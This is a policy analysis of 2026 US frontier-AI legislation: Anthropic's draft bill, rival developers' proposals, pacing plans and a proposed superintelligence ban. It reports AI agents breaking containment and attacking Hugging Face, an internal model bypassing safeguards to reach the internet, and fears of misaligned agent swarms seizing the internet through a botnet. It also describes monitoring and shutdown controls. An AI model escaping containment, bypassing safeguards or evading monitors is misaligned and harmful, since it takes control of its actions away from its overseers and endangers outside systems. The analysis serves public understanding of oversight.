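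Some early coverage focused on the figures instead. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people. This describes the blocking power fairly but omits that the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures and also limits its emergency orders to an "imminent catastrophic risk", as *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model by order, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the department to persuade a judge first.

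Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised two other features of the court procedure, in comments that Mowshowitz collected. The department would have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm from restricting a model but not the harm from leaving it unrestricted.

The requirement to rule out every alternative is a serious obstacle, because a developer can nearly always propose another safeguard. The one-sided instruction seems less important, because a judge would reach that stage only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and would be very unlikely to ignore that risk when weighing the developer's losses.

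The bill allows almost no rulemaking, which may matter most in the long run. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. Hashim points out that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems might achieve full recursive self-improvement in 2027. A company that expects such change has particular reason to want a law that officials can update. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

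### The reaction

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz found it unacceptable and was not sure it would make people safer than no law at all. In his view, Anthropic was offering to give up important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement, while Republicans still controlled Congress and would accept such a bargain. He thought opponents of regulation should be promoting this kind of bill.

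Mowshowitz wrote that first response before reading the full draft and relied on people who had read it, so the analyses by Calvin and by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI are better evidence of what the bill would do. Bullock, the most favorable of the safety-minded critics, called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had.

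Bullock still thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on rulemaking, which he called "almost nonexistent", and on the emergency power to shut a model down. He thought a new bill should go further than the FRONTIER Act because political support for safety laws had grown since July. But he preferred the draft's rules on auditors to the Act's, because auditors would be employed continuously and have better access to a developer's information. He thought the access provision needed more work and might conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

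Bullock later made the sharper criticism that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome checks at the lowest price. He suspected that Anthropic trusted itself to choose a good auditor, and asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do the same. The question is a good one because Anthropic had described this danger in June. Amodei's essay had also proposed that the government authorise and inspect any private evaluators, whereas the draft would have them register and vouch for themselves.

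The draft bill's timing annoyed people as much as its text. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the draft closely matched Anthropic's June framework and asked how anyone could watch the summer's incidents and still think those proposals sufficient. Bores slightly understates the changes, since the rules on containment and internal use were new, but neither set of rules would make it easier to stop a model's release before an accident.

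Critics also held Anthropic to its own condition for overriding state law. In June, the company had said that Congress should do this only if it passed a federal law that met or exceeded the "strongest measures" in the framework. The draft bill includes no licensing of evaluators and has a court decide everything afresh, so it does not meet that condition on any natural reading. According to the reactions Mowshowitz gathered, the draft was even weaker than existing state laws in some areas, including internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered.

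Calvin was angriest about the provision that would stop state courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. He argued that this, together with the high bar for federal action, would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Nate Soares agreed. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of human extinction from AI.

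This claim is hard to prove, because courts have had little chance to decide whether they can halt a frontier model under ordinary state law. But Mowshowitz notes that eight states were then suing OpenAI and asking for an order against further testing of advanced models until there were adequate safeguards. A law like the draft could have given OpenAI a strong argument against part of that request.

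The California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said the draft did too little to protect public safety. David Sacks warned that its lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If the bill kept the framework's revenue and spending tests, Sacks's warning would be hard to defend, since very few startups earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion on research.

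### The case for giving the executive less power

The best defence of the draft is that a president could abuse a power to stop AI models. Bullock himself wrote that rulemaking and emergency shutdown would be the easiest provisions to turn against a frontier company that a president disliked, and that someone who took safety seriously might therefore still want to limit them.

Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Actualno reported that the June restrictions followed phone calls between officials and company executives, and that some people in the technology industry feared officials could cut off access to their products on a whim.

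Others saw the same motive but were more critical of it. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic is terrified of an executive branch that could make it stop at a moment's notice, even though it admits it is doing something extremely dangerous. Hashim described the draft as Anthropic's way of protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted the company.

Fear of abuse is a sound reason for court review, but it does not justify the whole draft. The June framework already had protections aimed more precisely at favouritism, including equal treatment for equally capable models and temporary restrictions that would lapse without a court's approval. These protections would let the government act in an emergency while limiting how long it could misuse the power.

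Distrust of the president also doesn't explain the provision on state courts. If federal officials might refuse to act against a friendly company, or act only against an unfriendly one, states provide an independent check. Removing their power to suspend a model would mean that people could ask only the federal government to stop one on these grounds. And if Anthropic feared that officials would write bad rules on evaluators, it could have put basic licensing conditions in the bill.

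Mowshowitz adds that the government already stops models and does so badly. In his view, the restrictions on Fable 5 in June were improvised and permanently damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal procedure that let officials take a model down and then gave the company a quick court hearing.

### Cimino's reply

Cimino answered the critics on 18 October, two days after the leak, under four headings: preemption, blocking models, risk thresholds and updates since June.

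On preemption, he said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He compared it with federal laws on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The draft would let states keep their child protection and whistleblower laws and their common law on liability, and would resolve ambiguities in the states' favour.

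But he conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to bring it closer to the June framework. The revision would make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress do not want to pass any law unless it limits regulation somewhere, so a bill without preemption might fail.

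This answer doesn't address part of Calvin's objection. Liability law lets victims sue for compensation, usually after the harm. Calvin was concerned about court orders that prevent the harm, and preserving liability law does not preserve those orders. A promise to let states regulate a developer's shutdown capacity is also different from letting a state court order its use.

Cimino defended the principle that the Commerce Department should have to convince a court if it wants to block a model. He said the law should guard against abuse of this substantial power, but the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared blocking a model to urgent action against dangerous workplaces or chemicals, and offered to continue the discussion but did not promise a particular change.

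Mowshowitz objected that unsafe workplaces are an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible. He noted that even workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. If Anthropic wants that comparison to hold, an obvious first step would be to give the Commerce Department the same option.

Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. That may conflict with the draft's ban on any other agency or official suspending a model. If the draft were law and the government repeated June's export controls, the company could argue that they amounted to a suspension, and a court would have to decide. A sentence expressly preserving export controls would resolve the conflict.

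Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the thresholds from California law, that they did not relieve companies of liability, and that it was "probably time" to reconsider them. But California uses its definition mainly to decide which risks a developer has to describe in public, while the draft would use similar figures to decide when a court may stop a model. A high threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a developer can describe a remote risk before anyone has grounds to act on it.

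Mowshowitz replied that the Hugging Face breach had shown how badly the thresholds work, since it would not trigger anything. He is right that it would not trigger the power to block, but he seems to be mistaken about reporting. Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which closely describes that breach.

Cimino cited this reporting duty and the power to halt internal use as responses to the summer's incidents. Mowshowitz agreed that the power over internal use was a big improvement that filled a huge hole in earlier proposals. Cimino said Anthropic was considering stricter incident reporting, would soon propose requirements for evaluators and was still studying ways to prevent evaluator shopping. The company would also explore how the government could adjust the pace of frontier development.

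The concessions cover much of what the critics wanted, though the timing makes them less impressive. Anthropic had already suggested several remedies for evaluator shopping in June, so it could have put at least one of them in the bill without new research. Mowshowitz also rejected the explanation that the draft listed only some of what the company wanted. He argued that a bill a company circulates in Congress shows legislators what it is asking for, and that they may treat it as a starting point for compromise. That seems right, particularly for a company that, according to Mother Jones, spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

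The election soon made the draft's bargain look dated. Trahan's outline of 19 November would leave stronger state laws in force, which is more than Cimino offered. Anthropic might reply that a bill still needs either Trump's signature or a large number of Republican votes, and that a version with some preemption is more likely to get either.

Anthropic had not presented a revised text by 22 October, according to iXBT. On 5 November the law firm Baker Botts still described the leaked version as an early, private draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In his outline of 30 November, Amodei asks for more than the draft did, but the outline is an essay and contains no replacement for the clauses Cimino promised to rewrite.

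## Where Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia stand

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have gone further than the White House accord. Google DeepMind's chief executive wants an industry-funded body whose tests could become a condition of release. Microsoft's president wants some legal duties now and has raised the idea of government sign-off on new models. Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but that is little evidence of what they would support in Congress, because a company can accept a voluntary audit and still oppose a law that requires one.

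### Google DeepMind's standards body

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published the company's proposal under his own name on 14 July 2026. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He told Axios that June's export controls on Anthropic's models had been "a bit of a wake-up call", because Washington had no settled procedure.

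In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. The industry would provide most of the funding, since the body would have to pay for leading researchers and a great deal of computing. Independent experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

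The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier, whereas most laws and bills use a compute threshold. Foreign and open-weight models would be covered if they scored highly enough, and startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Hassabis expects developers to want the "frontier" label for its prestige. That may be true while testing is voluntary, but once a failed test could keep a model off the market, a developer near the cutoff would have a reason to score just below it.

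The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk abilities. For AI agents, they would also check for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. Hassabis proposes updating them, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.

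At first, developers could choose whether to submit a model, up to 30 days before release, the same window as in Trump's June order, and the body could not hold back the release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

That second stage would in effect let the body block a model's deployment, but only in the American market. A developer could still train a model that was likely to fail, use it internally or release it abroad. Hassabis says developers would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release, but he does not propose letting it withdraw a model. He also thinks the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, but he does not explain what would happen if one refused.

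Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the proposal had "no plan for what to do" if tests showed a model was dangerous. He is right about the voluntary stage and about models used internally, but he overlooks the compulsory stage, when a model that failed the tests could not go on sale in the United States. Mowshowitz collected his and other reactions in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

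A bigger gap is how the voluntary stage would give way to a mandatory one. Hassabis gives no date for the change and does not say who would judge whether the tests had worked. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

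### Where FINRA gets its force

FINRA is private, but the Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join a self-regulatory association registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA is the only such association for general brokerages. The Act also requires it to discipline members who break its rules. The SEC approves most of those rules, can change them and hears appeals against penalties. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public.

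Even with this statute, FINRA's power over its members is limited. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution restricts the power Congress can give a private body. An AI standards body might likewise need a government agency to confirm a decision to keep a model off the market, which would make it less independent of government than the comparison suggests.

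Hassabis says only that the federal government would oversee the new body. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would have the SEC oversee the body. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. He overlooks comparable laws for futures trading and the electricity grid, but neither those laws nor the SEC's cover AI developers.

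The voluntary stage could therefore begin without Congress, but the compulsory stage would almost certainly need a new statute. Hassabis's essay does not mention Congress or legislation, so his support for a federal law is mostly implied. Some further evidence comes from ARI, which counts Google DeepMind among the developers with a blueprint for federal legislation, and from Diario Libre, which reported that the company supports compulsory outside audits.

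### Doubts about the model

FINRA's own record is a reason for caution. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify, according to Kahn.

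An AI body might depend on its members even more than FINRA does. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, but a handful of frontier developers would provide most of an AI body's funding, so each would have much more influence over it. During the voluntary stage, a developer could also threaten to stop submitting models.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. They want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. They would also tie multi-year funding to guaranteed access, including to models used internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or access. This would deal with much of the problem, though somebody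 would still have to find the outside money.

They also point out that no FINRA inspection has produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every leading model would become a major target for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. They recommend settling the rules on classified information before the first such finding, because otherwise security agencies might gradually take over the body, or it might avoid testing the abilities that matter most.

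Despite these doubts, the proposal was unusually widely welcomed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman called it "thoughtful". Even Sacks initially thought it had merit, but he had turned against it by August. It probably appealed partly because its voluntary stage required so little of anyone. Hassabis had hoped to have the proposed body running by the end of the year, but the September accord instead left each company to hire its own auditor.

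### Microsoft, from licensing to sign-off

Microsoft proposed a detailed licensing scheme in May 2023, a week after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Its *Governing AI* supported a new regulator and a licence for both training and deploying the most capable models. To get one, a developer would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, have internal and outside experts test the model, and pass several checkpoints. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with one based on what models can do.

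Microsoft also wanted the data centres that run these models to be licensed. Its president, Brad Smith, explained why to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023). He compared the safeguards he wanted to the brake that catches a lift if its cable snaps. Developers would build brakes into AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and a licensed data centre would provide a second brake if the first failed. Smith also supported a bipartisan framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing under an independent oversight body.

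Smith returned to the subject in less detail in July 2026, when he told Fortune that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). He thought officials had been right to act on the security risk from Anthropic's Fable 5 but had only an export control to do it with. He said frontier models needed assessment before release and the government needed better tools, though it should not be "heavy-handed".

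In a BBC interview released on 11 October, Smith said that voluntary pledges such as the accord were a good step but no longer enough, according to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). He called for an emergency brake on AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, and a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems. He also wanted government evaluators to sign off on frontier models before release, which he considered the most important of the three measures.

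Requiring sign-off would let the government block a model, since an evaluator could withhold approval. But Smith spoke only of thinking about how to apply to AI what governments already know from inspecting milk and certifying aircraft, which is not a legislative proposal. He did not specify what standard a model would have to meet or how a company could appeal. The 2023 blueprint is still the better guide to what Microsoft might accept in a licensing law, but it is more than three years old.

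Smith also wants the United Kingdom to lead on global rules because he thinks its AI Security Institute is the best in the world at testing models. The institute could supply the evidence for an American decision, but Congress would still have to give someone the power to act on that evidence.

Nadella has expressed more general support. In September he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of placing evaluators inside companies, but said a handful of firms should not control AI, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. A month later he argued that companies should treat a model as a possible insider threat and keep its controls outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them (Mint's *Most trustworthy AI system demands least inherent model trust*).

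Nadella also wanted an "emergency brake" so that an authorised person could always stop a model mid-task. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* describes the post as a personal view and not a regulatory proposal. The company running the model would presumably control the brake, so we can infer little from his support for it about whether he would let an official order a shutdown.

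Nadella did not sign the accord, but what he and Smith have said since September indicates that this was not out of opposition to regulation.

### Meta and open-weight models

Meta built much of its position in AI by releasing model weights for anyone to download, so it has more to lose than most developers from a law that assumes they keep control of their models. It objected to California's SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it thought the bill would discourage open releases, and it declined to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025.

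The objection has some merit, because a duty to monitor or shut down every copy of a model would effectively ban open release. But open-weight models are hard to recall, which also strengthens the case for testing them before release.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already become more cautious by July 2025, when he wrote that the company would need to be careful about which models it released openly. By September 2026, Meta's models, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, had broken through safeguards, according to Common Dreams. This does not show whether Meta would support a law requiring outside audits, or tests that could stop an open release.

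### xAI and Elon Musk

Elon Musk has supported strict measures more than once while building a company they would cover. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. In August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI if it trained a large enough model.

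Kahn reports that in July 2026 Musk called Hassabis's proposal "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point for discussion. This praise does not commit Musk to supporting the compulsory stage.

xAI has meanwhile fought a state law in court. It sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the Justice Department brought a suit of its own. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a version based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the view of EPIC, a privacy group, that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

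The lawsuit is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it may appear, because Colorado's original Act mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, whereas SB 1047 concerned catastrophes. A person could reasonably support one and oppose the other. It is harder to explain why Musk started a frontier laboratory in the same month that he called for a pause, although he could argue that a pause binding everyone is better than stopping alone.

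### Nvidia's case against licensing models

Nvidia mainly sells the chips other companies use to train their models, so a law that slowed training could reduce its sales. Its chief scientist, William Dally, testified at the same September 2023 hearing as Smith but took a very different view, arguing that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development and that developers abroad could turn to other suppliers. He preferred to regulate how people use AI, with licensing for services in high-risk sectors where necessary, and he dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction.

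The first argument gained some support in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But some observers suspected that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of American models or used restricted Nvidia chips. If so, American companies and officials have more control over the frontier than Dally suggested.

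His case for regulating uses of AI looks weaker after the summer's incidents, because rules for hospitals or banks would not have covered the agent that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, may be reluctant to go further than the White House wants because Trump helped him get his job back. They say Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang in November after he resigned over a scandal.

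### The developers compared

The developers' positions on state law are the hardest to establish. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all want the United States, rather than a patchwork of states, to set the terms. But Hassabis's essay does not mention state law, and a developer can want a national standard without asking Congress to override stricter state ones.

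Anthropic's position seems to have shifted since its October draft. In November, Amodei wrote that he wanted states "largely free to adopt stronger protections". Charlie Bullock, who quoted that line, doubts that the company will lobby for it, according to Common Dreams.

"Unknown" means that the company's statements and actions described above do not settle the point.

| Developer | Supports a federal statute | Accepts mandatory testing | Accepts a blocking power | Wants state law overridden |
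|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, by CAISI | No in June 2026; possibly since November | Yes, on frontier safety, once a federal framework is in place |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, though its October draft requires a court order and an imminent catastrophe | Partly in October; Amodei favoured stronger state laws in November |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, by implication | Yes, after a voluntary stage | Yes, over deployment in the US, after a voluntary stage | Unknown |
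| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Probably: licensing in 2023, government sign-off raised in 2026 | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though it sued over Colorado's law |
| Nvidia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; it argued against model licensing in 2023 | Unknown |

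## Proposals to slow development by law, and proposals to ban it

Most of the rules in the FRONTIER Act and in the developers' earlier proposals apply when a company releases a model, or afterwards. By the autumn of 2026, some developers, legislators and safety researchers wanted a law to cover development too. Such a law would control whether a company could start training a model and what it could use the finished model for.

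Their main reason is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company wrote that it had not reached that point but that a partial version was already under way. By May, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

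In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so others cannot easily check the estimate.

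Rules that apply only when a model is released could miss much of the danger. A developer could use an unreleased model to build a second, and the second to build a third, before any outsider had tested the first. If the first model had an unnoticed flaw, its successors might inherit it, and they would probably be harder to understand and control.

### The employees' letter and the September essay

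In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This made the letter easier to sign, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

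"Pacing" sounds milder than "pausing", and the difference is partly substantive. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off (Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Under pacing, on this view, AI could keep improving at roughly its present speed.

Amodei asked for more than that on 12 September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI development had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The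 attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that agents can misbehave in this way, but much weaker evidence for his timetable.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

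The second step needs some government help even if every company is willing, because competitors that agree to restrict their output may break antitrust law. Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. He also suggested checkpoints: once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further.

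Altman and Musk endorsed the plan within hours, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. Hassabis and Nadella also backed it, while Huang disagreed (Parekh 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Trump dismissed the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

These endorsements committed the other executives to very little. Only Anthropic had promised to do anything immediately, and the plan did not yet specify a waiting period. Endorsing it did not make Altman, Hassabis and Musk supporters of the legislation that Amodei outlined eleven weeks later.

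### Five principles for a law

That outline, published on 30 November, came in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and has five parts, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess risks from alignment, monitoring and security before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
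2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models. Regulators could block a commercial release, internal use or training if they considered the risk unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with employee-like access, as supervisors do in some banks.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model could not contribute to research on improving future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
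5. **Pacing.** Developers could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The second principle goes much further than Anthropic's October draft bill, which would let only a court stop a model, and only to prevent an imminent catastrophe. "Unacceptable" risk is a broader ground than that, though the law would have to define it. Under the first principle, an assessment before training would depend on forecasts and on what the developer knew about earlier models.

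Amodei also wants the federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and he wants developers to remain liable, even if they comply with it, for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points, but worries that a developer could satisfy the first two principles with paperwork. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy.

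Altman and Brockman's essay of the same day resembles the fifth principle. Their shared limits would set successive thresholds and require new safeguards before AI crosses each one, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. They called for common industry standards so that companies that took longer over safety would not lose out to faster rivals. Both essays leave others to choose the thresholds and decide what safeguards each one requires, which is the hardest part.

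### How a waiting period would change a schedule

Amodei compares the fourth principle to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction from speeding out of control. A simple example shows how much the principle might slow a developer down.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 five months later, on 9 November. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January 2027 and could build the next one in 150 days with the new model's help. Suppose also that research goes twice as fast with the new model as with the old one. During the waiting period the developer keeps using the old model, so it gets half as much done each day.

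| Waiting period | Work done during the wait, in days at the new model's speed | Next model finished | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 May | None |
| 14 days | 7 | 7 June | 7 days |
| 60 days | 30 | 30 June | 30 days |
| 90 days | 45 | 15 July | 45 days |

A 90-day wait therefore delays the developer by 45 days. In general, a wait of *w* days delays it by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is how many times as fast research goes with the new model. If the new model speeds up research by 10%, the delay from a 90-day wait is about eight days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 81 days. So the rule delays developers most when a new model is a big advance, which is when people most need time to study it.

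The formula stops working when research becomes very fast. If the new model could build its successor in 30 days, the old one could do it in 60, before a 90-day wait ended. The successor would then arrive 60 days after the last model, 30 days later than it would have without the wait. A waiting period delays each model's contribution to research, but Congress would need a separate rule to guarantee a minimum gap between models.

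The example may overstate the delay caused by the waiting period, because it assumes that a better model speeds up all the work. Some of the work, such as a long training run, may depend mainly on the number of chips available.

A developer could get round such a rule by improving its models in small steps and arguing that none was "significantly" more capable than the last, or by describing capabilities research as something else, such as maintenance of its computer systems. Amodei acknowledged in September that limits on using AI to improve AI may be easier to evade than tests of a model's behaviour, according to NDTV Profit. Embedded evaluators could help, since they might see what a model was working on.

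### What OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed on their own

OpenAI was the first of the two to stop some of its work. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July, it paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed the work piece by piece, at what it called "great cost".

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks. Under its new procedures, an automated monitor is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

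OpenAI paused training and evaluation of capable models again in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained internet access. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic's main step has been to postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would give the company time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and has been moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

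The company is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. During those two weeks, the new model can still do safety and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. In the example above, a 14-day wait adds only a week's delay. A reasonable explanation for the short period is that a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind its rivals, whereas a law would make them wait too.

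Some critics suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October, according to Freedom Bunker. The prospectus also gave security as the reason, so it does not prove the critics right, but outsiders have little way to tell a deliberate delay from a late project. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

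Anthropic also kept releasing models after the September essay. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days later, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research.

Sacks and others ask why developers that are afraid of their own technology don't slow down. The autumn's events suggest that competition is one reason. Between mid-October and 18 November, while its rivals were announcing or planning pauses, Google released four Gemini 4 models. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless developer could therefore give the others a reason to become less careful. The pauses show that companies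 can stop for a few weeks when they want to, but longer delays would be much harder to sustain without a rule that binds everyone.

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, drew a similar conclusion from the September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, and that a developer could revise a voluntary plan as soon as it became inconvenient. Part 2 addresses some of this criticism by calling for a law.

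### The case for a ban

On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's first essay, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

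Sanders argues that the companies' leaders admit they do not fully understand what they are building. According to Common Dreams, he said that merely slowing down was like easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff, when a driver should "hit the brakes". After Part 2 appeared, Casar replied that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

The bill's effect would depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors Sanders and Casar, describes two kinds of system that the definition covers. The first could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The second matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could do so after easy modification.

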